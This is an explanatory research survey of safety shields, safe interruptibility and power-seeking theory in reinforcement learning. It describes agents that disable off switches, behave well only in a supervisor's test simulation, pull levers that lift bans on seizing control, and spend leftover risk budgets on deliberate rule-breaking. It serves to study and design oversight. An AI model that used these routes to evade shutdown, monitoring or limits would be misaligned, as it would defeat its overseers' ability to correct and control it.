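When something modifies an agent's actions, the agent may be able to get more reward in two ways. It can steer towards states where the modifications restrict it less, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch in advance. Langlois and Everitt call a tendency to do this an adversarial state incentive. The agent can also shape its choices, or the structure of its policy, to avoid triggering a modification, and they call a tendency to do this an adversarial policy incentive. They cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to defeat a filter that was a trained model.

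If a shield is exact and has a fixed substitute for each situation, the agent gains nothing from the second approach, because it could get the result of any unsafe choice by choosing the substitute itself. The agent can still gain from the first approach, which is directly relevant to power-seeking because a state where the shield removes fewer actions often gives access to more outcomes.

### What four algorithms optimise

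Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and move towards those that earn the most reward. They maximise reward directly, without using any information about how it comes about, so they have both incentives.

Q-learning's target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is calculated as if the agent will be free to take the best of all the actions in the next state. If a supervisor sometimes stops the agent in that state, the interruptions change which experiences the agent collects but not the target. Langlois and Everitt prove that the solution is the optimal policy for the world without the modifications, so Q-learning has neither incentive.

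An algorithm called Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of a single next action, r + γQ(s′, a′). In an ordinary MDP this is the action the agent takes next. In a modified-action MDP there are two candidates, and they give two algorithms:

- Virtual Sarsa draws a′ from the agent's own policy. Its solution is the same as that of Q-learning.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the environment actually received. Its estimates therefore include the effect of later modifications, but when it picks its current action it still assumes that this action will go ahead. It has the state incentive and not the policy incentive.

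Empirical Sarsa may also have no solution to converge to. In an example by Langlois and Everitt, one action looks best until the policy chooses it with certainty. A supervisor then replaces it with a harmful action, and the first action's value drops from above 2 to −0.8. A second action, with value 2, now looks better, but as soon as the agent switches to it, the first action looks best again.

### The off switch and the whisky

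Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in two small grid worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In Off-Switch, the agent has to reach a goal by crossing a square where there is a 50% chance that a supervisor stops it for the rest of the episode. The agent can prevent this by detouring to a button that disables the off switch.

In Whisky-Gold, a bottle of whisky stands on the direct path to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but from then on a random action replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time. Langlois and Everitt shrank this grid to four squares by two and biased the random actions away from the goal, so that being drunk would still be a disadvantage.

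The table gives the usual behaviour of the trained policies over 15 independent training runs per algorithm.

| Algorithm | State incentive | Policy incentive | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | No | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the algorithms both leaves the off switch alone and avoids the whisky. A designer wants the algorithm to ignore changes to its actions in the off-switch task but take account of them in the whisky task. Late in training, virtual Sarsa became somewhat more likely to disable the switch. Langlois and Everitt think the likely cause is that the fixed learning rate made training unstable. In a third experiment, where a supervisor tested the policy in simulation before letting the agent act, evolution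 strategies learned to behave well only in the simulation.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* had attributed similar results to the difference between off-policy algorithms, which can learn about one policy while following another, and on-policy algorithms, which learn about the policy they follow. Virtual Sarsa doesn't fit this explanation, because it is on-policy and still behaves like Q-learning.

The same difference would affect the robot in the lobby, which has nine possible end states, six of which require it to seize control of the building. Suppose a mask blocks "seize control", but the robot is allowed to pull a lever in the lobby that turns the mask off. A robot that maximises its reward pulls the lever whenever the best end state is one of those six, which is the case for two thirds of reward functions. For a robot that learned to ignore the mask, pulling the lever only adds a step, because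 it estimates values as if "seize control" were already available.

### Safe interruptibility

For this reason, an algorithm that ignores interference looks attractive. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) looks for such algorithms. In its example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot learns from these interruptions as part of its task, it does better by staying indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

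Orseau and Armstrong therefore treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy instead of an event in the environment. An agent is safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it still learns to act as would be optimal if it were never interrupted again. Q-learning has this property. Sarsa lacks it, but gains it with a small change to the update, which then uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. Langlois and Everitt call the resulting algorithm virtual Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of the property for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

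This property suits exceptional interruptions, such as stopping a robot that is about to damage itself, but it suits a permanent prohibition less well. A robot that acts optimally for a building without the rule will keep choosing the laboratory door, and the shield will have to override it on every delivery.

### A ban without exceptions

The proofs for Q-learning and virtual Sarsa also require the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. An agent can learn to ignore the off switch because the supervisor lets it pass half the time, so it experiences what happens afterward. A strict shield always blocks forbidden actions, so those actions never meet the condition.

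Orseau and Armstrong met the same difficulty, finding that interrupting an agent with certainty in some situations can prevent it from learning the optimal policy. In their framework, a request to interrupt the agent therefore succeeds only with probability θ, which rises towards 1 during training. One schedule they prove sufficient is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, about 7% of requests would still fail after a million steps. A smaller c lowers this figure, but never to zero. The agent stays indifferent to interruptions because a few of them always fail, which an absolute prohibition can't allow.

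A variation on one of their examples shows what Q-learning does when every interruption succeeds. A robot in a workshop can earn 0.9 per step by staying there, or 1 by going out to the yard. It could earn another 1 on its way back, but a supervisor always sends it back with no reward for that step. The discount rate is 0.5.

| Policy | Return with no supervisor | Return if the supervisor always intervenes |
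|---|---|---|
| Stay in the workshop | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Keep going to the yard | 2 | 1.33 |

Staying in the workshop is the best permitted policy. Whether Q-learning finds it depends on the initial value of the forbidden action in the yard. The robot never executes that action, so the value never changes, but Q-learning still includes it when taking the maximum over actions in the yard. The robot learns to stay in the workshop if the value is 0, but if it is 2, the robot overvalues the yard and keeps going there forever, earning 1.33. The switch happens at 1.6. In effect, the algorithm solves a task in which the forbidden action ends the episode and gives its initial value as the reward.

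Q-learning under a strict shield doesn't reliably ignore the prohibition. It solves the restricted MDP if the forbidden actions start with low enough values, or if the update leaves them out of the maximum, as Kalweit and colleagues recommend. In either case, the power-seeking results apply to it, including the tendency to pull the lever. The outcome is harder to predict with a neural network, because training in other rooms also changes the estimate for the forbidden action.

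Less is known about policy-gradient methods, which train many robots and language models. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classes them, like ordinary Sarsa, as not safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether engineers can easily modify such methods to make them safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt ran a basic policy-gradient algorithm called REINFORCE in a one-step task that tended to execute whichever action the policy made least likely. REINFORCE behaved differently from the other four algorithms, and they left a precise account of its behaviour to future work. A mask inside the policy avoids the question, because the updates then follow the true gradient for the restricted MDP.

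### What the program records after an override

Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would avoid the whisky in the Whisky-Gold task if the program recorded the action the agent chose instead of the random one that replaced it. The drunkenness would then count as part of the environment. Designers of shields can also choose which action to record. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two update rules for a replaced action, and both record something about the agent's original choice.

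The table applies these and two other rules to the delivery robot when the shield sends it down the corridor instead of into the laboratory. In the third row, a punishment of 1 replaces the reward of 0 for that first move.

| Update rule | Learned value of choosing the laboratory | Learned value of choosing the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Record only the executed action | Its starting value | 8.1 |
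| Credit the choice with the substitute's reward | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Punish the choice | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Preemptive shield | Not on the list | 8.1 |

Under the last three rules, the best route is the same and the robot fully accounts for the shield when it plans. Only the credit rule leaves it indifferent between the corridor and the forbidden door.

Crediting the agent's chosen action causes more trouble when actions are continuous. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, 2025) study filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Many unsafe actions then have the same replacement and therefore the same return, an effect they call action aliasing. Suppose a robot one metre from a wall is limited to 0.5 m/s. It moves at 0.5 m/s whether its policy proposes 0.6, 1.5 or 3. If the best speed is 0.3 and the policy proposes 1.5, a slightly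 lower proposal changes nothing, so the learning algorithm gets no signal that the robot should slow down.

The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed action and its replacement. With a weight of 1, the penalty is 1 for proposing 1.5 but only 0.01 for proposing 0.6, so the algorithm can learn to move its proposals back toward the safe range. Markgraf and colleagues tested this on four tasks, with seven training runs per setting. For A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm with a random policy, the penalty greatly improved returns when balancing a pendulum or a simulated quadrotor. It slightly improved returns when managing a building's energy use, and slightly reduced them in a navigation task where the shortest route runs close to obstacles. These results are for the best of four penalty weights, and on the pendulum too large a weight could reduce returns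 considerably.

A designer can also build the filter into the policy and calculate how each change in the proposal would change the executed action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is built in or external, and that A2C makes identical updates in both cases. For TD3, whose policy proposes a fixed action in each state, the built-in filter did worse on three of the four tasks without a correction for aliasing. With the correction, the built-in filter matched or beat the external one but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

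A penalty for overrides can also create a new reason to prefer states with fewer prohibitions. Suppose a robot explores by picking a door at random in one step out of ten, as many algorithms do. One room has four permitted doors, and another has four doors of which the shield forbids two. With a penalty of 5 per override, the robot loses an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.25 in reward per step in the second room. An algorithm that learns the value of its own behaviour, including exploration, will therefore favour the first room even if the two rooms otherwise offer the same rewards. This preference makes a car keep further from walls, which designers usually want, but it also makes a robot keep away from people if the prohibitions apply only where people are present.

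### Adding or removing the shield after training

Engineers sometimes train an agent without a shield and add one when they deploy it. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this can force the agent into safe but suboptimal behaviour. Most such shields don't intervene until the agent is about to do something unsafe, and by then it may have already missed better alternatives.

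Adding a shield after training also changes the figures for the lobby example. A robot trained without the mask tries to seize control under two thirds of reward functions. In those cases, what happens next depends on the substitute action the engineer chose.

| Shield on "seize control" | Ends up off | Ends up in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Present during training | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Added later, substitute "enter the office" | 1/9 | 8/9 |
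| Added later, substitute "switch off" | 7/9 | 2/9 |

With "switch off" as the substitute, every attempt to seize control ends in shutdown. This works only if the robot has learned to value control somewhere harmless, such as a simulation, and hasn't learned about the substitute. If it trains with the same shield for long enough, it will choose the office whenever it prefers a desk to being off, and the figures will return to those in the first row.

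The shield can also replace a blocked action with the agent's own next choice. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with Q-learning, whose estimates directly give the best action the shield allows. In the lobby, this would produce the figures in the first row without retraining. It can fail in longer tasks, where the estimates for permitted actions may include rewards that the shield will later block.

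Recent work on robots mostly recommends training with the filter in place. In *FAITH* (2026), the reward contains no safety term, and the policy adapts to the filter's interventions by experiencing their effects. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports that policies trained this way for a "touchdown" game learn to "cooperate with the filter" by avoiding unnecessary overrides. This is consistent with the delivery robot's indifference to overrides, because an agent trained without penalties learns to avoid only those that lower its reward. The shield sent the delivery robot along the best permitted route, so overrides didn't lower its reward, whereas a filter that interrupts a move in a game may replace it with a poor one.

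Such an agent can come to depend on its shield. *Turning Safety into Competence* describes using the same filter in training and deployment as critical to its method. The optimality theorem of Oh and colleagues likewise applies only to the policy and filter together. Markgraf and colleagues describe the policy itself as an unsafe policy acting in a safeguarded environment. Without its shield, a delivery robot trained with the credit rule might enter the laboratory on its next delivery.

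*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) argues the opposite, that engineers may discard a shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy. That can be right when the shield is preemptive and the policy is a table with one permitted action for each state, because removing the shield doesn't change the table. Discarding the shield is riskier when the policy is a neural network that still scores every action, as the Craftax agent's collapse without its mask showed. The paper recommends keeping the shield as a monitor when the policy has no safety guarantee of its own.

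## What changes if a small risk or a budget of violations is allowed?

In many environments, no useful action is completely safe. A delivery robot in a busy hall has some chance of hitting a person whichever way it drives. Classical shields, such as those of Alshiekh and colleagues, do not account for how unlikely a harm is. If every action has even a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the winning region is empty and no such shield exists. If a few riskless actions remain, the shield blocks nearly all the others. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck and colleagues describe a slippery corridor where a classical shield allowed only 2% of the choices made by an agent trained purely for reward.

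In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) propose limiting the probability of harm instead. For example, an autonomous taxi might have to keep its chance of a collision below 0.5%.

Such a limit would help the robot on the icy path, which could never fetch a parcel from square 4 because it might slide over the edge. Suppose it slides forward in one of every hundred attempts to reverse. To fall, it has to slide from square 4 to square 5 and then slide again, so the risk of falling is about 1 in 10,000 per trip. If the chance of ever falling must stay below 0.001, the robot can fetch nine parcels. A tenth trip would exceed the limit, so it then has to stay off the ice.

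### Constrained MDPs

The limit on laboratory entries made the delivery task a constrained MDP. The general problem, the subject of a 1999 book by Altman, is to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γ_cᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

Here C is the cost of an action and d is the budget. The costs have their own discount rate γ_c, which may be 1. If the first violation has cost 1, everything else has cost 0 and γ_c = 1, the expected total cost is the probability of ever committing a violation. A limit on the probability of a violation is therefore a special case of a budget on expected cost.

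Because costs are never negative, a budget of zero is an absolute ban on incurring them, and the agent must look ahead and stay out of any state where it can no longer be certain of avoiding one. The remaining states are the winning region of the safety game, if the opponent can choose exactly the outcomes that have positive probability. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) likewise note in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their shield for probability limits is almost the same as the classical one when the agent must be safe with probability 1.

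For any larger budget, the discount factor on costs, γ_c, matters a great deal. Suppose seizing control of a building costs 1, the budget is 0.05 and γ_c is 0.99. A robot that waits 299 steps can then seize control with certainty and stay within budget, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. *ProSh* (2025), which also uses a shield to enforce a budget, guarantees a limit on expected cost discounted in this way. Discounting may suit costs such as wear on a machine, but γ_c should be 1 for a single irreversible harm.

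### A budget for seizing control

In the lobby example, six of the nine possible outcomes require the robot to seize control of the building. Suppose the designer lets the robot seize control with probability at most 0.05. If the best outcome is one of the six, the robot's optimal policy is to seize control with probability 0.05 and otherwise go to the best permitted outcome. Averaged over all reward functions, the robot seizes control with probability 6/9 × 0.05, or about 0.033.

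| Budget for seizing control | Ends up off | Ends up in the office | Ends up in control | POWER of the lobby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.750 |
| 0.05 | 0.322 | 0.644 | 0.033 | 0.758 |
| 1 (no rule) | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.667 | 0.900 |

POWER here is the average best return among policies that respect the budget. It rises only slightly because the robot can reach the extra outcomes just one time in twenty.

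Under the budget, the robot rarely gains control, but trying to seize it is still optimal for two thirds of reward functions, the same share as with no rule. An absolute ban reduces that share to zero. As with the laboratory door, any advantage is enough to make the robot use the whole budget.

The designer also has to decide what period the budget covers. If the robot prefers control and starts each day in the lobby with a new budget of 0.05, the probability that it seizes control within 20 days is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

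### Checking each action separately

An absolute ban is easy to enforce because a shield can check each action by itself. If no action ever adds any risk, the total risk is zero. Early shields for probability limits kept this simple check. Jansen and colleagues compute, for each action, the smallest probability of harm the agent could achieve after taking it. Their δ-shield allows an action a if

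δ · risk(a) ≤ the risk of the safest action,

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it allows everything.

A δ-shield compares actions with each other because in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed threshold would block them all. The δ-shield always allows the safest action. In experiments with *Pac-Man* and warehouse robots, shielded agents committed fewer violations and needed far fewer episodes to learn. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of relative threshold for the game *Snake*, calculating the risks during play.

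However, a δ-shield doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose a robot has to cross three roads. The first two each have a safe bridge, but the robot can also cross at street level, where a car hits it 10% of the time. The third road has no bridge, so the robot's total risk is at least 10%. (The numbers are from an example by Heck and colleagues.) The designer sets a limit of 20%.

| Crossings at street level | Total risk |
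|---|---|
| Third road only | 10% |
| Third road and one other | 19% |
| All three roads | 27.1% |

At the first road, the minimum risk is 10% if the robot uses the bridge and 19% if it crosses at street level, so a δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows both. The figures are the same at the second road, so the shield allows both again, and the robot can exceed the limit. To prevent this, the shield would have to account for what the robot did at the first road.

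A δ-shield can also be too strict, because it judges each action's risk relative to that of the safest action. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every risky action for any δ above zero, even one whose risk is well within the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that both failures can occur for every δ and every limit strictly between 0 and 1.

A fixed risk threshold for each action also lets small risks add up. In one of their lava tasks, Pranger and Könighofer block every action whose risk is above 0.01, or above 0.001 in a stricter version. Suppose the robot can make repeated trips to the edge of the lava, each with a 1% risk of falling in. The looser threshold allows every trip, but over a hundred trips the robot has a 63% chance of falling in.

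The shrinking allowances of Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this. For a limit of 0.05, the allowances might be 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, halving at each step. In their proof, they consider the last step at which the system uses the task policy. The risk before that step is at most the sum of the earlier allowances, and the risk from then on, when the backup policy takes over, is at most the allowance for that step. This check is still simple and guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, but it also rules out many policies that would have met the limit.

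### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

When the limit on the probability of harm is zero, a classical shield is guaranteed to make every policy safe and to leave already safe policies unchanged. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct a five-state MDP in which no shield can guarantee both.

Suppose a lift takes the robot to the first or second floor with equal probability. Each floor has a safe door and a door into a laboratory, and the robot may enter a laboratory with probability at most 0.5.

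| Door chosen on the first floor | Door chosen on the second floor | Chance of entering a laboratory | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 | Yes |
| Laboratory | Safe | 0.5 | Yes |
| Safe | Laboratory | 0.5 | Yes |
| Laboratory | Laboratory | 1 | No |

Suppose the lift stops on the first floor and the robot chooses the laboratory. If the shield blocks this choice, it interferes with the policy in the second row, even though that policy is within the limit. A fully permissive shield must therefore allow the choice. By the same argument applied to the third row, it must also allow the laboratory on the second floor. But the shield then lets the policy in the last row enter a laboratory every time.

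The limit applies to everything the robot might do, but the shield has information only about what the robot has done in this run. The policies in the second and last rows behave identically on the first floor, so the shield cannot distinguish them there. A limit of zero avoids this problem because entering either laboratory breaks the rule, whatever the robot would have done on the other floor.

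The example extends to other limits. For a limit of 0.05, suppose harm occurs with probability 0.025 whatever the robot does, the robot takes the lift with probability 0.05, and otherwise nothing happens. The robot stays within the limit only if it enters a laboratory on at most half of its lift rides, so the problem reduces to the original one.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

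No shield can provide both guarantees, so Heck and colleagues define three kinds that weaken one of them. All three can depend on the robot's past choices.

The optimistic shield assumes that if chance had taken the robot elsewhere, it would have acted as safely as possible there. At each step, the shield calculates how much riskier the robot's choice is than the safest one, multiplies this by the probability of having reached that step, and adds the result to a running total. It allows a choice if the total stays no higher than the limit minus the smallest risk achievable from the start. At the three roads, the total can therefore reach 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Crossing the first road at street level adds 0.09. Doing the same at the second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and take the total above 0.1, so the shield sends the robot over the bridge. In the lift example, though, either laboratory adds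 exactly the 0.5 allowed, so the shield permits both and the overall risk exceeds the limit.

The pessimistic shield is based on the worst case for every alternative, so the robot has to act safely before it may take a risk. At the first road, the shield allows only the bridge. This restriction rules out enough of the worst case for the robot to cross the second road at street level, with a total risk of 19%. In the lift example, the shield blocks both laboratories.

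A saturated shield always enforces the limit, and allowing any further policy would break the limit. The lift example has many such shields. One lets the robot choose the laboratory only on the first floor, and another only on the second. A third lets the robot choose the laboratory with probability up to 0.3 on the first floor and up to 0.7 on the second.

| Shield | Laboratory on the first floor | Laboratory on the second floor | Highest possible chance of entering one |
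|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Blocks | Blocks | 0 |
| Pessimistic | Blocks | Blocks | 0 |
| Optimistic | Allows | Allows | 1 |
| Saturated, first version | Allows | Blocks | 0.5 |
| Saturated, second version | Blocks | Allows | 0.5 |

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit that some policy can meet, but someone still has to choose where the robot may take risks. Their program bases this choice on a record of the robot's past choices. It starts with a classical shield and goes through the record, allowing each choice if the worst policy that the enlarged shield permits would still meet the limit. The order matters, because allowing a useless risk early can leave no room for a useful one later.

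The program can also build the shield while the robot works, but it must wait until the end of a run before allowing anything new. Otherwise, it would allow the first laboratory whenever the lift stopped on the first floor and the second laboratory whenever the lift stopped on the second floor, so the robot would enter a laboratory in every run.

### How much a limit gains in practice

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four small simulated tasks, with agents that pursued reward and ignored safety, preferred safe choices, or acted at random. The table shows results for the reward-seeking agents with a limit of 20%. The δ-shield is a variant that compares differences in risk instead of ratios. Each percentage of choices is the share the shield allowed.

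| Task | Risk with no shield | Classical shield: choices allowed | δ-shield: risk and choices allowed | Constructed shield: risk and choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 97% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77% | 47.9%, about 100% | 9.7%, 91% |
| Drone delivery, small map | 24.0% | 21% | 24.0%, about 100% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Drone delivery, large map | 91.2% | 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 20.0%, 74% |

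The δ-shield exceeded the limit in two of the four tasks. On the large map it stayed within the limit and allowed more than the constructed shield, but nobody could have relied on that. The classical shield had no risk in any task. The pessimistic shield allowed no more than the classical one, and the optimistic shield was no better than the δ-shield.

With stricter limits, the gains mostly disappeared. At a limit of 1%, the constructed shield allowed 22% of choices on the small drone map, compared with 21% for the classical shield, and the two were equal on the large map and in the corridor. Designers would probably want a limit of 1% or less for serious harm, and at that level the shield was hardly more permissive than an absolute ban in these tasks.

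The constructed shields were fast enough to use, checking at least 700 choices per second. But they require the exact transition probabilities, while a classical shield requires only knowing which transitions are possible.

### Stating the risk in advance

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is both sound and optimal for a limit on the probability of breaking a rule. Every policy it permits meets the limit, and the best policy that does so is available to the agent. This result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the shield requires more information from the agent.

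The agent starts with a violation budget equal to the limit. At each step, it chooses an action and also assigns a budget to every state that might come next. The shield applies two conditions. Each next state must get at least the smallest risk achievable from there, and the average of the new budgets, weighted by their probabilities, must not exceed the current budget y:

E[v(s′)] ≤ y,

where v(s′) is the budget for next state s′. If the probabilities are uncertain, the condition must hold for the worst values in the permitted range.

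In the lift, the robot has a budget of 0.5, and the amounts it assigns to two equally likely floors can't average more than that. It can assign 1 to the first floor and 0 to the second, which lets it enter the laboratory on the first floor only. It can do the reverse, or assign 0.5 to each and enter the laboratory on either floor with probability 0.5. It can't assign 1 to both, because the average would be 1.

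The limit holds because a state in which the rule is broken must have a budget of 1, and the average budget can never rise. If the robot broke the rule in more than half of its runs, the average budget would end up above 0.5, which is impossible.

Heck and colleagues require a fully permissive shield to leave every acceptable policy unchanged, using only the robot's path and choices. Their proof works because two policies can make the same choices on the first floor but different ones on the second. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require only that each acceptable policy have a permitted counterpart that takes the same actions and also assigns budgets. The policy that enters only the first laboratory has such a counterpart, but the policy that enters both does not, so the shield can distinguish them before the lift stops.

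Full permissiveness in this sense requires the exact smallest risk for each state. With approximate figures, there is a loss of

ε = e / (e + p − b),

where e is the largest error, p the limit and b the estimated smallest risk at the start. With e = 0.001, p = 0.05 and b = 0.01, ε is about 0.024. Every acceptable policy then has a permitted counterpart that behaves the same way in at least 97.6% of runs.

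The main disadvantage is that the agent has to learn how to assign budgets. Engineers can attach the type of shield that Heck and colleagues study to any finished policy, but this one needs budgets, which a policy that only chooses actions doesn't supply. The extra choices can also slow learning. In their 2025 paper, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested an earlier version, designed for known probabilities, with limits between 0.1% and 5%. It stayed within the limit throughout training in every task and earned more reward than two standard algorithms for constrained problems. In a task where nearby lava made the shortest route too risky, the shielded agent took much longer to learn than an unshielded one, which took that route.

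This construction makes the remaining budget part of the agent's state. An agent with a larger budget can do everything it could do with a smaller one, and sometimes more, so its POWER is at least as high. Unused risk is therefore a resource, and the agent may have reason to save it for when a violation would increase its reward most. The power-seeking theorems for finite MDPs don't directly cover this case, since the budget can take infinitely many values.

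### Accidents and deliberate violations

A limit on the probability of violations counts accidental and deliberate ones alike. If the designer allows a 5% risk because the environment is unpredictable, an optimal agent may use any part of that 5% not taken up by accidents to break the rule on purpose.

Suppose the people in the office hand the robot the building's controls 1% of the time. An absolute ban on control forced the robot to switch itself off, but a 5% limit lets it work in the office. If its reward favours control, however, the robot can use the other four percentage points to seize control directly from the lobby. Lowering the limit to 1% would make this rarer but not prevent it, because the robot could switch itself off 99% of the time and seize control the other 1%.

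The designer can instead mask the action "seize control" and set a 1% limit on the probability of the robot gaining control in any other way. The robot can then do its job in the office, and no reward function makes it optimal to seize control from the lobby. The mask has to cover every deliberate route, including any door from the office to the control room. People also have to be able to accept the 1% risk, since a robot whose reward favours control has no reason to hand the controls back.

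## How far do the theorems apply to agents that are actually trained?

The power-seeking theorems concern what is optimal for most of the reward functions in an orbit. A trained robot has one goal, which it learned from a reward that somebody chose and which may differ slightly from that reward. Several philosophers doubt that we can learn much about such a robot by counting reward functions, and Turner has come to share some of these doubts. A mask affects this dispute because it removes outcomes from the count.

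### Keeping options and taking control

Power helps with many goals, but an agent with one of those goals won't necessarily pursue power. Thorstad points out that most people would benefit from more money, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Even an agent that does pursue power may stop well short of permanently disempowering humanity, the outcome that arguments for an AI catastrophe depend on.

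Thorstad thinks the theorems support only a preference for keeping options, including the option of staying switched on, and that Turner and colleagues offer little argument for their conjecture about taking resources from others. POWER measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, and those goals could include helping people. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any topping that one of them suggested, so each friend has complete power over the order.

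In the lobby example, a robot can switch itself off, settle at one of two desks or run the building in one of six ways. If it is banned from seizing control, it still tends to avoid switching itself off, but staying on can then only lead to a desk, so keeping its options open threatens nobody. Thorstad's distinction is less reassuring if the ban overlooks a door from the office to the control room, because the robot then takes the same first step whether its goal is to sit at a desk or run the building.

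### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about an agent whose desires were drawn at random. The strength of its desire for each possible outcome is drawn separately, from a distribution symmetric about the same average. Gallow proves that, for any two acts, the agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. If no two of n acts can lead to the same outcome, each act has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the agent's favourite, which is 25% for three acts.

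This is compatible with the power-seeking theorems. In the masked lobby, switching off is as likely to be better than the first desk as worse, and the same is true of the second desk. But switching off is the best option only one time in three, because it has to be better than both desks. Gallow finds the same effect in a game where an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Most plans begin with waiting, so an agent with random desires is more likely to wait.

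Gallow also finds that an agent with random desires is biased towards keeping its present desires, at least in many simple decisions, and towards acts that leave less to chance. The second result assumes that the desires follow a normal distribution. The expected value of an uncertain act is an average over several outcomes, so it varies less across random desires than the value of a certain outcome does. Its standard deviation is proportional to √(Σp²), where the p are the probabilities of the outcomes. The standard deviation is twice as large for a certain outcome as for four equally likely outcomes, so the certain outcome is more often the best option, and also more often the worst.

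None of these biases is towards survival, resources or better technology, and the preference for having choices can work against survival. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent with random desires is more likely to play Russian roulette than to stay safe, because staying safe ends the game, while an agent that plays and survives faces the same choice again.

A ban on outcomes weakens this appetite for risk. Suppose a robot can park for good or cross an icy yard, where it has a one-in-six chance of falling into a pit and staying there for ever. Beyond the yard are k desks where it may settle. If the rewards for parking, the pit and each desk are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, and the robot doesn't discount the future, crossing is best with probability

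1/12 + (5/6) · k/(k + 1).

| Desks the robot may use | Chance that crossing is best |
|---|---|
| 9 | 83% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 1 | 50% |

Crossing offers more choices but leaves more to chance, so two of Gallow's biases conflict. In an online discussion, Gallow reported having no idea which would be stronger in a given decision of this kind. Here the preference for choices is stronger once the rule permits two desks.

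*The Veto Variable* replies to Gallow that an argument about shutdown doesn't need random desires. If a goal takes time to achieve, switching off too early makes the agent less likely to achieve it. A mask doesn't change this, because the delivery robot has to stay on to deliver its parcel whether or not it may use the laboratory door. Once the parcel has arrived, the robot no longer has this reason to stay on, unless its goal has no end. The paper also concedes that the size of any general bias is an open question.

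### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney makes weaker assumptions than Gallow about how the agent gets its goals. Tarsney assumes only that the probability distribution over utilities treats all outcomes alike, gives some probability to every range of utilities and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney describes a situation by the lotteries over outcomes that the agent can bring about in it. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent whose utilities are drawn from this distribution is more likely to choose the first.

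Real choices rarely have this form, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Removing a mask does, because the robot can still do everything it could do before. One example is the lever in the lobby that lifts the ban on seizing control. If pulling it takes no time, doing so is strictly better for two thirds of reward functions and makes no difference for the rest. A robot that tosses a coin when indifferent therefore pulls the lever five times out of six.

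In other cases, no ranking by power predicts what a random agent will choose. Tarsney's proof compares two options. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome and then picks one of the rest at random, each with equal probability. The second makes one outcome of the agent's choice three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and all others worth 1, prefers the first option, while an agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and all others worth 0, prefers the second. The table gives the expected utilities for the lobby's nine outcomes and for the three that remain after the ban.

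| Agent and number of outcomes | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please, nine outcomes | 1 | 0.91 |
| Hard to please, nine outcomes | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Easy to please, three outcomes | 1 | 0.80 |
| Hard to please, three outcomes | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The two agents still disagree after the ban, so removing outcomes doesn't make power a better guide to this choice.

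Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can do no better, whatever its goals. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects power-seeking to be more predictable in agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than in agents with many rivals, for whom pursuing power is risky and may mean giving up other things they want, such as a quiet life.

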